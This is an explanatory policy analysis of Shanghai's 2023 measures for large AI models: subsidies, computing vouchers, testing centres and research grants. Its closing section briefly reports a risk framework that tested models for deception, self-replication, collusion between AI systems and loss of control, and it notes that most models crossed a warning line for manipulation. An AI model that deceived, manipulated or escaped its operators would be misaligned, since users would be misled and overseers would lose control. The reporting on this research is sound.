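# Shanghai's 2023–2025 measures to promote large AI models

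## What the Measures say and whom they were meant to help

Shanghai's Measures on large AI models are a policy notice in which five city authorities set out eleven kinds of support for the companies and institutes that build such models. The authorities signed it on 20 October 2023. The Chinese text is *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023), roughly "Several measures to promote the innovative development of large AI models in Shanghai". Its first-named issuer is the Economy and Informatization Commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会), the city's industry authority, whose office printed the notice for distribution on 7 November. A law firm's summary, Akin's *Measures in Shanghai to Promote the Innovative Development of Large-Scale AI Models* (2023), gives that day as the date of issue.

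"Large model" is the notice's short name for a large-scale pre-trained model. Developers first train it on an enormous and fairly general body of material, then adapt it to particular jobs. They need computing power, which means the use of AI chips, usually rented by the card (one chip board) and the day. They also need corpora, the prepared text, images or other data from which the model learns. In late 2023 chips were the tighter constraint, according to Chen Liang, the head of a Chinese law school for AI, whom *多地竞跑AI大模型赛道* (Qi Xu 齐旭, 2023) cites on the shortage of computing power.

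### A notice under a 2022 regulation

The Measures, which are not themselves a law, carry out the *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), as their preamble states. The standing committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, adopted that law on 22 September 2022, and it took effect on 1 October that year.

Much of the notice repeats, for large models, tasks that the city already had for AI in general. Under article 13 of the regulation, city departments should set up a public computing platform and help small firms through computing rewards. Article 16 encourages the testing of algorithm models, article 18 encourages firms to trade data products through the Shanghai Data Exchange, and article 32 allows priority for AI projects in energy quotas. The AI industry fund, which the city promised in 2023 to strengthen,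 also appears in article 33. The Measures added the focus on large models and a few concrete terms, chiefly a rent subsidy.

They impose no duties on developers and contain no penalties. A company that ignored them would have missed some support and nothing else.

### The eleven measures

The first two measures concern the ability to build models, and the next three cover the supply of computing power, chips and data. Measures 6 and 7 deal with applications, and the last four deal with what the notice calls a first-class environment. The issuers seldom named the beneficiaries, so readers mostly have to infer them from who would receive the money, the service or the customers.

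| No. | What the city promised | Who stood to gain | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A support plan for large models: special rewards for major results, backing for basic research and new model designs, priority in three city funding programmes | Model developers, research institutes | General support through named programmes; no amounts |
| 2 | A national-level centre to test models for performance, safety, ethics and compatibility; help in shaping national standards | Model developers, standards bodies | Named institution |
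| 3 | A city platform to dispatch computing power; easier energy quotas for qualifying data centres; a reward for builders who finish by the end of 2024 and accept city dispatch; a rent subsidy of up to 10%; data-centre links of at least 100 Gb/s | Data-centre builders, model developers | Figures, except for the builders' reward |
| 4 | Large-scale trials of local AI chips; help in fitting chips and software together; a testing centre for both | Chip firms, developers who switch to their chips | Named institution and general support |
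| 5 | A corpus alliance, a framework for intellectual property in data, a corpus section on the Shanghai Data Exchange | Data holders, model developers | Named institutions |
| 6 | Demonstration projects in fields from manufacturing and drugs to digital government; state-owned enterprises and public institutions to open their operations to large models and prefer tested products | Model developers, state-owned users | General support and a purchasing preference |
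| 7 | Centres for AI in science, with shared computing power and research data, for fields such as life sciences and weather | Research institutes | Types of institution; no amounts |
| 8 | Large-model districts in Pudong and Xuhui; international exchange in Lingang; places in talent schemes and help with household registration | Skilled workers, model developers | General support in named places |
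| 9 | A space for open-source applications, support for open-source communities, recruitment and incubation of young firms | Start-ups, open-source developers | General support |
| 10 | Regular contact and compliance guidance for public online services that run on large models; trials of new forms of regulation | Operators of public AI services | Administrative service |
| 11 | A stronger AI industry fund and more private capital | AI firms seeking investment | Named fund; no amount |

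All the figures are in measure 3, and only one concerns money, a rent subsidy of up to 10%. A company that spent 10 million yuan on rented chips could recover at most 1 million. To qualify, it had to be a Shanghai entity, use the chips to develop a large model, and rent capacity that the city's dispatch system covered. Officials would then set the rate according to the size of the computing cluster and the quality of the results. Those criteria probably suited an established developer better than a team of ten. The city offered data centre builders only an "appropriate" reward, also after an assessment.

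The notice sets no target for the number of models or recipients. It also gives no total budget, so outsiders cannot check later spending against one. Qi reported that two poorer places, Chengdu and Ningxia, had announced yearly limits for their computing vouchers of 10 million and 40 million yuan respectively.

Under Measures 2 and 6, developers could choose whether to use the testing centre, but state-owned bodies were to give priority to models that had been tested and evaluated. Testing could therefore help a developer sell to these bodies. The city's 2022 regulation already expected state bodies to lead in adopting products from an official list of demonstration applications. The 2023 edition of that list, the Economy and Informatization Commission's *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023), opens with large models in industries such as manufacturing, finance and medicine. Private companies that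 only wanted to use someone else's model got no subsidy of their own from the Measures.

Some of the promised support already existed. Fan reports in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* that Xuhui's Foundation Model Innovation Center, a cluster of offices and services for large-model firms, opened in August 2023. Two months later, Measure 8 encouraged Xuhui to build a large-model district. The cluster's later growth is therefore poor evidence of what the Measures achieved.

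### What each issuer brought

The notice does not assign measures to particular issuers. The matches below are inferences from Article 6 of the 2022 regulation, which is the best guide because it divides AI work among the city's departments.

The Economy and Informatization Commission plans and coordinates the whole AI industry, which covers most of the eleven points. The Development and Reform Commission coordinates major projects and infrastructure, so it is partly responsible for the data centres in measure 3. The fourth signatory is the office of the Shanghai party committee's cyberspace commission, a Communist Party body. Article 6 makes the city's cyberspace authority responsible for supervising online content. Measure 10 clearly falls to that authority because many public AI services must complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing under national rules.

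The Science and Technology Commission (STCSM) funds research. Article 24 requires it to set up a special AI project within the city's major science and technology programme, one of the three programmes that measure 1 opened to large models. Measure 7, on AI for science, also fits its remit, and article 6 gives it a role in governing AI technology. The Finance Bureau's role is less clear. Under article 31, city and district finance departments focus support on products such as first-run AI chips and first versions of AI software, which is similar to measure 4's support for new chip and software products.

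### Beijing and Shenzhen

Beijing and Shenzhen had moved about five months earlier. Beijing's 21 measures, in the English version from Beijing Municipal Government (2023), cover much the same ground. The nineteenth closely matches Shanghai's tenth, under which officials keep in regular contact with developers and guide them through security assessment and algorithm filing. A companion plan aimed for Beijing's core AI industries to grow 10% a year, to 300 billion yuan by 2025, according to Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*. Global Times reported a further goal of self-sufficiency in computing chips. In October 2023 Beijing also adopted a separate computing voucher scheme. Shenzhen's plan for 2023–2024 came with a group of AI funds with an intended size of 100 billion yuan, as Huanqiu (环球网) reported in *人工智能产业布局提速*. Shanghai's notice has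 no output target or fund size. Separately, by June 2023 the city had extended an interest subsidy for AI projects, worth up to 1.5 percentage points, to the end of 2027.

### Status after 2025

The title of the Measures gives the period 2023–2025, but the text has no expiry clause. Its last line provides only that the notice takes effect on issue. A copy of the Economy and Informatization Commission's notice on the Development and Reform Commission's website is labelled 现行有效, "currently in force". The copy appears to be a printout from a legal database, since its links lead to one. The label is undated and may well be from before the end of 2025, so it does not establish that the Measures are still in force.

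The city's general rules on official documents allow two readings of how long the Measures last. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市行政规范性文件管理规定* (2019) governs "administrative normative documents", a class of published, generally binding texts that rank below government rules. Such a document lasts five years if the issuing agency states no period of validity, so the Measures would run until October 2028. But if "2023–2025" in the title counts as a stated period, the Measures lapsed automatically unless the issuers extended them.

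It is doubtful that the Measures are a normative document. Normative documents must have numbers that distinguish them from an agency's other papers, and the Measures' number, 沪经信智〔2023〕608号, has no obvious mark of that kind. They also normally take effect at least 30 days after publication, with some exceptions, but the Measures took effect immediately. If the Measures are not a normative document, the five-year rule does not apply, and their formal validity matters less than whether any department still pays or acts under them.

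No single successor with the same scope has appeared, and no repeal is known. Later policies have instead taken over parts of the ground. The first arrived while the Measures were still running: the Shanghai Municipal Government General Office's *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* (2024), a city-wide AI plan of December 2024 that implements the same 2022 regulation. It had the kind of targets that the Measures lacked, among them more than 100 EFLOPS of AI computing power by the end of 2025. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.)

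The Economy and Informatization Commission's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), a notice dated 28 July on the wider use of AI, is the closest thing to a replacement for the 2023 Measures. The commission drafted it with other departments and district governments but issued it alone. It provides 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing power, 300 million for the use of models and 100 million for corpora. It raises the city's maximum rent subsidy to 30%, and district money can bring the total to 100% for up to a year, with preference for young and small firms. Companies that use other developers' models also become eligible for a subsidy. The preamble cites national AI policy and the city's 2024 programme, but neither mentions nor repeals the 2023 Measures.

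By September 2026 The Paper (澎湃新闻), in *申论｜上海如何破解算力、语料、场景三大堵点，构筑世界级AI产业集群* (2026), was treating the 2025 notice as the current policy and reporting another 1 billion yuan of vouchers every year from 2026. Other policies cover single sectors or themes, and STCSM (上海市科学技术委员会), in its account of 2025, lists separate ones on cloud computing for AI, open-source software, robots and manufacturing. In July 2026 the Economy and Informatization Commission issued *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), which offers up to 20 million yuan for work on technologies such as specialised industrial models. The city's plan for emerging industries to 2030 includes AI evaluation infrastructure, according to Jiemian News (界面新闻) in *上海：构建“芯—模—云”生态体系* (2026).

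The most recent of these policies, an October 2026 plan for AI in industrial services, keeps the 30% ceiling on rent support and offers up to 5 million yuan each for using models and buying corpora. *上海印发AI赋能工业服务业方案* (Phoenix, 凤凰网, 2026) interprets the plan as a shift from encouraging companies to develop AI towards making AI services affordable to them. On rent, at least, the newer terms have in practice replaced those of the Measures, whatever the Measures' formal status, because a developer would have little reason to apply for 10% where 30% was available.

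## Subsidies for computing power, models and data

The 10% rent subsidy and the builders' reward in measure 3 both depended on the city's dispatch platform, which in effect matched customers with data centres that had unused chips. The reward was meant to bring chips onto the platform, and the subsidy to attract customers to rent them.

The city had already planned such a platform. Its guidance on unified dispatch, *上海市推进算力资源统一调度指导意见*, aimed to connect at least four facilities by the end of 2023 and make 1,000 PFLOPS (one EFLOPS) available for dispatch. It also mentioned computing vouchers for research bodies and small firms. Shanghai had little AI capacity at the time. Wei Zheng, an official at the city's communications regulator, told China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2023) that about 5,675 PFLOPS was in use at the end of 2022.

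The Measures do not specify how much of a data centre's capacity the owner had to open to dispatch, which matters because an owner with one long-term tenant has almost none left to offer other customers.

### Pudong's draft reward for builders

The Measures called for the city and its districts to act together on the reward for builders. Under Pudong district's draft rule on AI and digital transformation, a builder would have to complete a cluster of at least 1,000 cards between 1 January 2024 and 31 December 2025 and accept dispatch to qualify for the reward. The district would pay a maximum of 2–4% of the actual investment in AI servers, or of the rent for them, in stages that were each spread over three years.

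If a builder spent a hypothetical 200 million yuan on servers, the reward would be 4 to 8 million yuan. That seems too little to determine whether anyone builds a data centre, though it might persuade an owner to join the platform.

It is unclear whether Pudong adopted the draft, so the 2–4% figure is best read as a proposal. No adopted version has turned up, and the latest known version in force is the district's June 2023 rule, which predates the Measures. The draft was to run from 28 December 2024 to 28 December 2026 under a 2022 district policy, but by March 2026 Pudong's rules for its industry fund were based on a newer policy.

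### From rent subsidy to vouchers

The July 2025 notice from the Economy and Informatization Commission replaced one modest subsidy with three vouchers. The last column below is calculated from the official terms.

| Voucher | Total | Maximum support | Limit per applicant | What the terms imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 600 million yuan | 30% of rent from the city; up to 100% for at most a year with district money | None stated | At 30%, the total would support 2 billion yuan of rent |
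| Model use | 300 million yuan | 50% of the approved contract | 5 million yuan | A 10 million yuan contract reaches the limit; 60 such awards use up the total |
| Corpora | 100 million yuan | 30% of the approved contract | 5 million yuan | A contract of about 16.7 million yuan reaches the limit; 20 such awards use up the total |

The model voucher covers calling another developer's model in the cloud or installing one on the company's own systems. Pudong's draft had already proposed a model voucher at the same 50% rate. The corpus voucher covers purchases from unaffiliated sellers.

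The notice also dropped the condition that rented capacity be under city dispatch. The commission's March 2025 plan for AI cloud services had still tied a computing subsidy to locally dispatched services. The July text offers builders up to 10% of the cost of projects that install "autonomous" (自主) computing facilities, a term that in these policies points to domestic technology. This rate is well above the one Pudong proposed, but it applies to a narrower group.

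Some English reports overstate these sums tenfold. Jin (2025), in *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation*, put the subsidies at 10 billion yuan. The Chinese text gives 6亿, 3亿 and 1亿 yuan. Since 亿 means 100 million, they add up to 1 billion. The city's own English summary, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), has the right figures.

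### Claiming a voucher in 2026

The Economy and Informatization Commission set out the application rules for 2026 in *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), dated 30 April. It planned four application rounds for the year, and the first ran from 8 to 27 May. The notice gives no subsidy rates, so the July 2025 rates presumably still applied.

A company can claim subsidies for AI computing power that it rents from an unaffiliated supplier, but not for storage, networking or security services. It must not have received other city money for the same project. The company can apply on the commission's website, or its supplier can apply through the city's dispatch platform. In 2023, the platform was instead used to determine which capacity qualified. District officials check the application first and send their opinion to the commission within a week of the deadline.

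Applicants need a special audit report from an accounting firm, linking their spending to contracts, settlement statements and bank payments. For ordinary VAT payers, only the amount before tax counts. Applicants for computing vouchers must also list every job they ran, with start and end times to the second, and bring the original log files to the review for spot checks.

The commission's specimen list illustrates this with an imaginary company that rents 128 Nvidia A800 cards for 90 days, or 11,520 card-days. For most of the quarter, the company runs one job on 72 cards and another on the remaining 56. Near the end, a single job uses all 128. The jobs total 10,190.05 card-days, or 88.46% of what the company rented. The other 1,330 or so card-days are gaps between jobs.

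The notice does not give a formula for calculating the refund from the list. Officials might base it on all the computing power the company rented or only on what it used. The form's heading describes the list as a basis for checking and calculating the subsidy, which suggests that use matters. Qingpu district's October 2026 scheme pays up to 30% of the cost of computing power actually used for research and development. The table shows both methods at an illustrative price of 100 yuan per card-day before tax.

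| Support rate | Refund on rented card-days | Refund on used card-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (2023 maximum) | 115,200 yuan | 101,901 yuan |
| 30% (2025 city maximum) | 345,600 yuan | 305,702 yuan |
| 100% (city and district together, up to a year) | 1,152,000 yuan | 1,019,005 yuan |

With 10% support, the choice of counting method is worth at most about 13,000 yuan to the company. With 100% support, it is worth at most about 133,000 yuan, so a fully supported company still has a reason to keep its cards running if officials count only actual use.

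No list of recipients or total paid has come to light for either the 10% subsidy or the vouchers. Companies may well have received support under both, but the public figures are only for money on offer, and reports disagree on the amount for computing vouchers. Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026) puts it at 600 million yuan a year, while GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) gives 1 billion. The larger figure equals the 2025 total for all three vouchers, so the second report may have counted all three as computing vouchers.

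Meanwhile, the number of subsidies on offer has grown. Qingpu's scheme gives each applicant up to 15 million yuan a year. The July 2026 manufacturing policy offers up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent computing power for industrial models and agents, according to Yicai Global (2026). In October, Putuo district was considering subsidies of up to 50% for digital advertising firms, Yicai (第一财经) reported in *上海普陀拟出台算力扶持新政 数字广告企业补贴最高可达50%* (2026).

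### Corpora

The Measures promised institutions for data but no money. Besides the corpus alliance and the Data Exchange section, measure 5 called for incentives based on what each data holder contributed. The corpus voucher came almost two years later and pays the buyer, so it helps data holders only if it brings them sales.

The Measures do not mention the best-documented institution, Kupas (库帕思), an AI corpus company that opened in Shanghai in March 2024. About a year later its chief executive, Huang Haiqing, told Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊) that it held 260T of finished corpora, presumably terabytes, in one general collection and several for particular industries. The company also promised 300 scarce datasets over three years. Volume is a poor measure because a terabyte of video holds far less text than a terabyte of books, and the article does not report sales or customers. It is not known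 how many of the 300 datasets Kupas has delivered.

The city's December 2024 plan aimed for about 50 successful demonstrations of open industry corpora by the end of 2025. For that year, STCSM reports a public portal for corpus services, a second version of a corpus tool platform, ten group standards and three industry standards. It also lists several large releases, including a training corpus whose first languages were Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. It does not give the number of successful demonstrations. It also does not credit any of this work to the alliance or the Data Exchange's corpus section, so it is unclear what those two bodies have delivered.

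### The Xuhui and Pudong clusters

A young company may find it easier to get support through one of the two large-model clusters. By April 2024 nine companies were offering more than 50,000 GPUs to tenants of the Foundation Model Innovation Center (模速空间) in Xuhui, its operator told Shanghai Daily for *Shanghai accelerates AI model development with professional incubation base and upgraded models*. The article does not report how much of this capacity tenants rented. By the end of 2025 the centre had a computing "supermarket" with 16 suppliers and more than 150 large-model firms, according to STCSM.

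Tenants must apply for the centre's computing subsidy themselves, but the 2026 forms include a letter of recommendation from the centre's operator, 上海大模型生态发展有限公司. In the letter, the operator confirms that the applicant is a tenant, vouches that it is developing well and proposes a percentage of rent for the city to cover. This gives the operator influence over the subsidy, although the notice sets out no criteria for choosing the percentage.

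Pudong's cluster (模力社区) had attracted nearly 200 companies by the end of 2025, and its buildings are now part of the Zhangjiang AI Innovation Town. Under the 2025 notice, eligible companies in such "AI towns" can receive three vouchers of 1 million yuan each, one for each kind of cost, covering up to 100% of that cost. At the assumed price, the computing voucher would last the imaginary company with 128 cards about 78 days, and a team renting eight cards more than three years.

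To qualify for computing, model and data vouchers in Zhangjiang's AI Innovation Town, a company must have its registration, actual business and tax account inside the town's boundaries, according to the Zhangjiang Science City management office's *关于2026年第2季度张江AI创新小镇“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”专项政策受理工作的通知* (2026). A company that moves its registration out before payment loses the money. The office accepted applications for the second quarter from 1 to 7 July and reviewed them, but the city made the final assessment.

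### Capacity against the target

Shanghai's target for 2025 was 100 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity. The city had more than 120 by the end of that year, according to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang powers Shanghai's push to become computing hub*. Lin-gang's capacity alone had grown from 3 EFLOPS in early 2023 to more than 40. The March 2025 cloud plan sets the next target at 200 EFLOPS by 2027, with over 70% of it "autonomous and controllable".

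Reported capacity grew about 21-fold in three years, but that ratio is rough. The 2022 figure was an estimate, and the same chip scores much higher when it calculates with less precise numbers. The dispatch guidance specifies the precision used for its targets, but the 120 EFLOPS figure is given without a stated precision.

The growth is also hard to attribute to the Measures. Two days before the authorities signed them, China Securities Journal reported that five large centres with a combined capacity of more than 10 EFLOPS were already coming into operation, including sites of SenseTime, Tencent and Alibaba. Demand for AI computing was rising across China, and companies would have built centres in Shanghai even without a small reward.

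The platform is closer to what the Measures promised. In February 2026 it managed nearly 20 EFLOPS, according to China Securities Journal. That is far more than the one EFLOPS the city aimed for by the end of 2023, but only about a sixth of the city's capacity. The rest is not necessarily idle, since large technology companies use much of their own computing power. STCSM also reports work in 2025 to connect the city's main dispatch platforms with one another, so the single citywide system described in the 2023 text had evidently not absorbed the others.

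### Criticism of local computing subsidies

Most of the criticism concerns Chinese cities in general. Huxiu's article argues that many local governments give computing vouchers to companies whose main cost is tokens, the units developers use to charge for access to a finished model. It adds that entry requirements shut out small teams, that leading companies get most of the benefit, and that some applicants could inflate their use to collect more.

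Shanghai's scheme avoids part of this problem. It has offered a voucher for model use since 2025, and in 2026 the commission added "Token voucher" to the voucher's name. The job logs and audits make it harder to fake usage, but they also take time and require companies to pay accountants, which is a heavier burden for a company with five employees than for one with 500. The clusters may ease that burden for their tenants, but a small company elsewhere in the city has to rely on its supplier or do the work alone.

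It is harder to judge whether the city has built too much computing capacity, because the sources cited here don't say how much of Shanghai's capacity is in use. The brokerage GF Securities, cited by Huanqiu (环球网) in April 2026, argued that more supply does not by itself match computing power to demand. A manager at a computing company told China Securities Journal that piling up capacity had left the industry with low energy efficiency and capacity that was hard to use. The Tencent executive Tang Daosheng said in the same newspaper in June that computing power had long been in somewhat short supply, and that the answer was to use it better. Both views can be right, because a city can have spare older chips while developers queue for the newest ones. In April 2025 the Economy and Informatization Commission ordered data centre operators to report their capacity and how full their racks were,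 as part of a national count, but a full rack can still hold unused chips.

The city does not appear to have answered these critics directly. Pan Yan, a deputy director of the commission, said in February 2026 that Shanghai would keep building "moderately ahead" of demand while deploying more local chips and improving its support policies. The commission's director, Tang Wenkan, promised that good models would not lack computing power in the city, according to GMT8 Press' *In Shanghai, there is no shortage of computing power for good models* (2026). So the city accepts some spare capacity to avoid a shortage.

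The evidence for duplication between cities is stronger. Wenzhou's municipal government office (2025) adopted computing and model vouchers a month after Shanghai and described the model voucher in almost the same words. *词元（Token）券来了！江苏印发支持人工智能创新发展有关实施方案* (Ziniu News 紫牛新闻, 2026) describes the vouchers that neighbouring Jiangsu introduced in October 2026. Jiangsu and its cities together pay up to 50% of computing costs, with a limit of 5 million yuan per applicant. At the maximum rates, a company with a bill of 10 million yuan would recover 5 million in Jiangsu and 3 million under Shanghai's ordinary 30%. Shanghai pays more on bills above about 16.7 million yuan. A company that can choose between the two may collect a subsidy for computing power it would have rented anyway.

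Huxiu's article proposes that local governments phase out such subsidies over three to five years and accept one another's vouchers through a national platform. Jiangsu's scheme expires in June 2027. In Shanghai, the 100% support ends after a year for each recipient, but the 2025 notice sets no end date for the 30% support.

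## Model testing and research grants

The testing centre in measure 2 was to examine performance, safety, ethics and compatibility (适配), but the Measures do not define these terms. Compatibility probably means how well a model runs on particular chips and software, since measure 4 uses the word in that sense and includes plans for a separate centre to test it.

Use of the centre was voluntary, so the Measures did not stop a company from selling a model that nobody outside the company had tested. National rules separately require tests for registration.

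### The preference for tested models

Measure 6 is a loose rule that state-owned bodies should prefer tested models. Under it, a public hospital choosing between two similar models at the same price should favour the tested one. But the text does not specify how much more the hospital could pay for a tested model, or whether the test must be done at the new centre. It also sets no pass mark, so a model with a poor result would qualify, although a sensible buyer would ask to see the result. It is unclear whether any buyer has applied the preference.

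### What became of the centre

There is no known record of the centre opening, or of an operator or test results under its name. The city may have dropped the plan or left the work to other bodies. The plan for emerging industries that Jiemian News reported still includes evaluation infrastructure, so the city may not consider the work finished, or may want more capacity.

Xuhui's Foundation Model Innovation Center is one of several bodies that do part of what measure 2 described. SHINE's *First incubation hub for AI foundation models unveiled in Xuhui* lists testing and assessment among the center's planned services. China Daily's *Shanghai's innovation center fuels AI large model development* and CGTN's *Shanghai leads with China's first AI model innovation hub* (April 2025) both include evaluation among its five platforms. The city's own *Inside Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center*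 (July 2025) lists five platforms without evaluation: computing power, data, finance, talent and matching developers with customers. The operator may have closed the evaluation service or just regrouped what it offers, but a changed list in promotional articles is weak evidence for either.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that builds the Intern models, has its own platform for evaluating language models. Its team's paper *OpenCompass* (2026) reports inconsistent criteria and fragmented data and procedures, problems that a national centre could have helped with. No known document connects the platform to measure 2.

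A public testing service called 智测能手 (roughly "smart testing expert"), which opened on 14 September 2026, is more clearly connected to the issuers of the Measures. The Shanghai Information Security Testing, Evaluation and Certification Center (上海市信息安全测评认证中心) built it under the guidance of two of them, the Economy and Informatization Commission and the party committee's cyberspace office. According to the cyberspace office's announcement, the service is for AI companies in Shanghai and elsewhere in China, especially small and medium-sized ones.

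One part of the service automatically tests models for illegal content, discrimination and factual errors, then gives the developer a verdict and suggestions. Other parts check whether AI-generated material carries the required labels, detect deepfakes and audit software code. According to the announcement, judgments of whether a model's output breaks the rules are at least 95% accurate. The figure does not separate missed violations from false alarms, which matters because a developer can check a false alarm by hand but may never notice a missed violation.

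The announcement does not mention the Measures or identify the service as the promised centre. It also does not say that anyone will publish the results for individual models, so a state-owned buyer would presumably have to ask the developer for them.

### Testing for medicine and finance

The best-documented testing centre is for medicine. Shanghai AI Laboratory opened it on 3 January 2025, with twelve of the city's healthcare institutions as its first validation units, according to Xinhua's *China sets up first medical large model application testing center in Shanghai* (2025). The process starts with a qualification check and a model review, followed by a safety assessment, trials in medical scenarios and an ethics review. The centre then tracks how the product is used. This process covers at least three of the four subjects in measure 2, since the scenario trials are a kind of performance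 test.

Tracking could be the most useful step. A model that answers prepared cases well may do worse when doctors enter incomplete notes, and a test before launch can miss that. Xinhua does not say how long the tracking lasts or what happens when a model performs badly. No results from the centre have been found.

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, said the centre would evaluate AI applications across Shanghai's healthcare system. The laboratory, itself a developer of large models, would then be in charge of assessing other developers' products. The hospitals' involvement may reduce this conflict of interest, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without published results.

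In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Industry Association (上海市人工智能行业协会) issued a standard for testing medical large models, which took effect on 1 August. It covers the models' performance and their ability in medical scenarios. It is unknown whether the medical centre uses the standard.

In December 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the corpus company Kupas released an updated system for evaluating financial models, along with a report and a test dataset (Qiao Xiang 乔翔, 2025, *“2025金融大模型评测体系”发布*). The tasks come from real financial work, and the report is meant to help institutions choose a model. An earlier version came out in 2024. Here too the organisers have interests in the market, since one builds models and the other supplies training data.

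Measure 2 also promised to support Shanghai organisations that led or joined work on national standards for large models. More than three months before the Measures, a Shanghai AI innovation centre had already become head of a national task force on such standards, with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, 360, Huawei Cloud and China Mobile as joint leaders, according to *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023). A national standard on evaluation, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分：评测指标与方法* (2025), took effect on 28 February 2025. Its chapter on metrics is divided into understanding and generation, so the standard seems to deal mainly with performance. It is unclear how much of the standard came from the Shanghai-led group.

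### The 2025 research grants

STCSM and Shanghai AI Laboratory invited applications for basic research on large models in April 2025. The call, STCSM's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), set out nine technical directions, with up to two projects in each and a fixed 500,000 yuan per project in the first stage. STCSM announced the awards on 14 October in *关于2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项的立项通知* (2025).

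| Direction | Aim | Institutions that won grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots that explore and teach themselves new skills | Shanghai Jiao Tong University; Fudan University |
| 2 | Models that keep learning and develop together | Shanghai Innovation Institute (上海创智学院); Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 3 | Better reasoning on scientific tasks | Shanghai Jiao Tong's industrial technology institute; East China Normal University |
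| 4 | Agents that plan long, complex tasks | Fudan University; Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 5 | Models whose outputs can be traced to their sources | Shanghai Jiao Tong's industrial technology institute; Tongji University |
| 6 | Improving low-quality training data | Fudan University; Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 7 | Robots that combine control of force and position | Fudan University; Shanghai Jiao Tong's industrial technology institute |
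| 8 | Efficient understanding of long videos | Shanghai Jiao Tong University; East China Normal University |
| 9 | Detecting AI-generated content and tracing the model behind it | Zhejiang University's Shanghai institute; Fudan University |

The technical grants could therefore total at most 9 × 2 × 500,000 = 9 million yuan. The call also offered up to three grants of at most 250,000 yuan each for research on managing and evaluating the programme, bringing the maximum total to 9.75 million yuan. STCSM awarded exactly that amount to 21 projects, so it awarded every available grant at the maximum amount.

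The grants were small. At the illustrative price of 100 yuan per card-day used earlier for the vouchers, 500,000 yuan would rent about 14 cards for a year, with nothing left for salaries. That could support experiments on a modest model but not training a leading one. The whole first stage cost about 1% of the 1 billion yuan in vouchers the city announced in July 2025.

Any organisation registered in Shanghai could apply, but all 18 technical grants went to universities and research institutes. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its industrial technology institute won eight, and Fudan won five. Each institution could submit only one application per direction, so a large university had to choose among its own teams. In *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025), NYU Shanghai warned its researchers of a possible internal selection and gave them less than a week to express interest.

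The laboratory received the grant applications and negotiated the outputs, targets and evaluation methods with the teams that passed review. A team that could not reach agreement with the laboratory lost its grant. This let the laboratory steer the work towards problems it cared about, which may help coordination but leaves less room for a team that disagrees with its approach.

In the second stage, one project per direction can receive another 1 million yuan if it earns an "excellent" rating. That adds at most 9 million yuan for technical work, plus 250,000 for one management project. The first-stage projects ran from 1 November 2025 to 30 October 2026, four months later than the call had planned. No second-stage awards are known, but it may be too early for them. Although the call was labelled a "first batch", no later batch or 2026 call is known.

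Neither the call nor the award notice mentions the Measures, but there is some circumstantial evidence of a connection. Measure 1 promised support for research on the theory of general-purpose AI, AI for science, robots and new model designs, and the nine directions cover many of these topics. The project numbers also contain the letters SHZDZX, which usually denote Shanghai's major science and technology programme (上海市科技重大专项). Measure 1 opened that programme to large models, but the 2022 regulation already required an AI project within it, so the grants might have existed without the Measures.

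### What "safety" means

The word 安全 in measure 2 can mean either safety or security. On a narrow reading, the centre would check whether a model produces forbidden content and whether its answers are reliable. On a wider reading, it would also check whether the model could help someone carry out a serious attack or could escape its operators' control.

Most of the evidence favours the narrow reading. The only other measure to use the word is measure 10, where it refers to the security assessments for public online services. The 2026 testing service tests for illegal content, bias, errors, missing labels and deepfakes. Its code audit also covers some components of AI agents, but it checks for ordinary software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

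The grants show a similar emphasis. Directions 5 and 9, on traceable outputs and the detection of generated content, are the closest to safety. Their four projects received 2 million yuan, or 22% of the technical funding. Traceable outputs are easier to check, and a good detector helps against deepfakes, but neither direction calls for research into whether a model has dangerous abilities. By comparison, STCSM's *关于发布2025年度关键技术研发计划“新一代信息技术”项目申报指南的通知* (2025) offered up to 2 million yuan for a single project on mathematical software for Chinese chips.

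Directions 1, 2 and 4 received 3 million yuan between them to make robots, models and agents more autonomous. Their stated aims do not include testing whether people can still control the resulting systems, but the call requires every applicant to assess the ethical risks of the planned work. The laboratory could also have added safety targets when negotiating with the teams, but the agreed targets do not appear to be public.

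The main evidence for a wider reading is Shanghai AI Laboratory's research. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which deals with severe risks, including misuse of AI and loss of control over it. A companion report from the laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the approach to leading models of the time in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

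Under the framework, crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, while crossing a "red line" means they should suspend development or deployment. None of the tested models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results apply to models from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about the more capable models of late 2026.

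A Shanghai institution that works closely with the city can therefore test for much more than forbidden content. But the framework appeared 21 months after the Measures, so it is poor evidence of what five city authorities meant by one word in October 2023. Their wording allows such tests, because the list of subjects in measure 2 ends with 等 ("and so on"). However, none of the city's known testing services for large models has adopted them.

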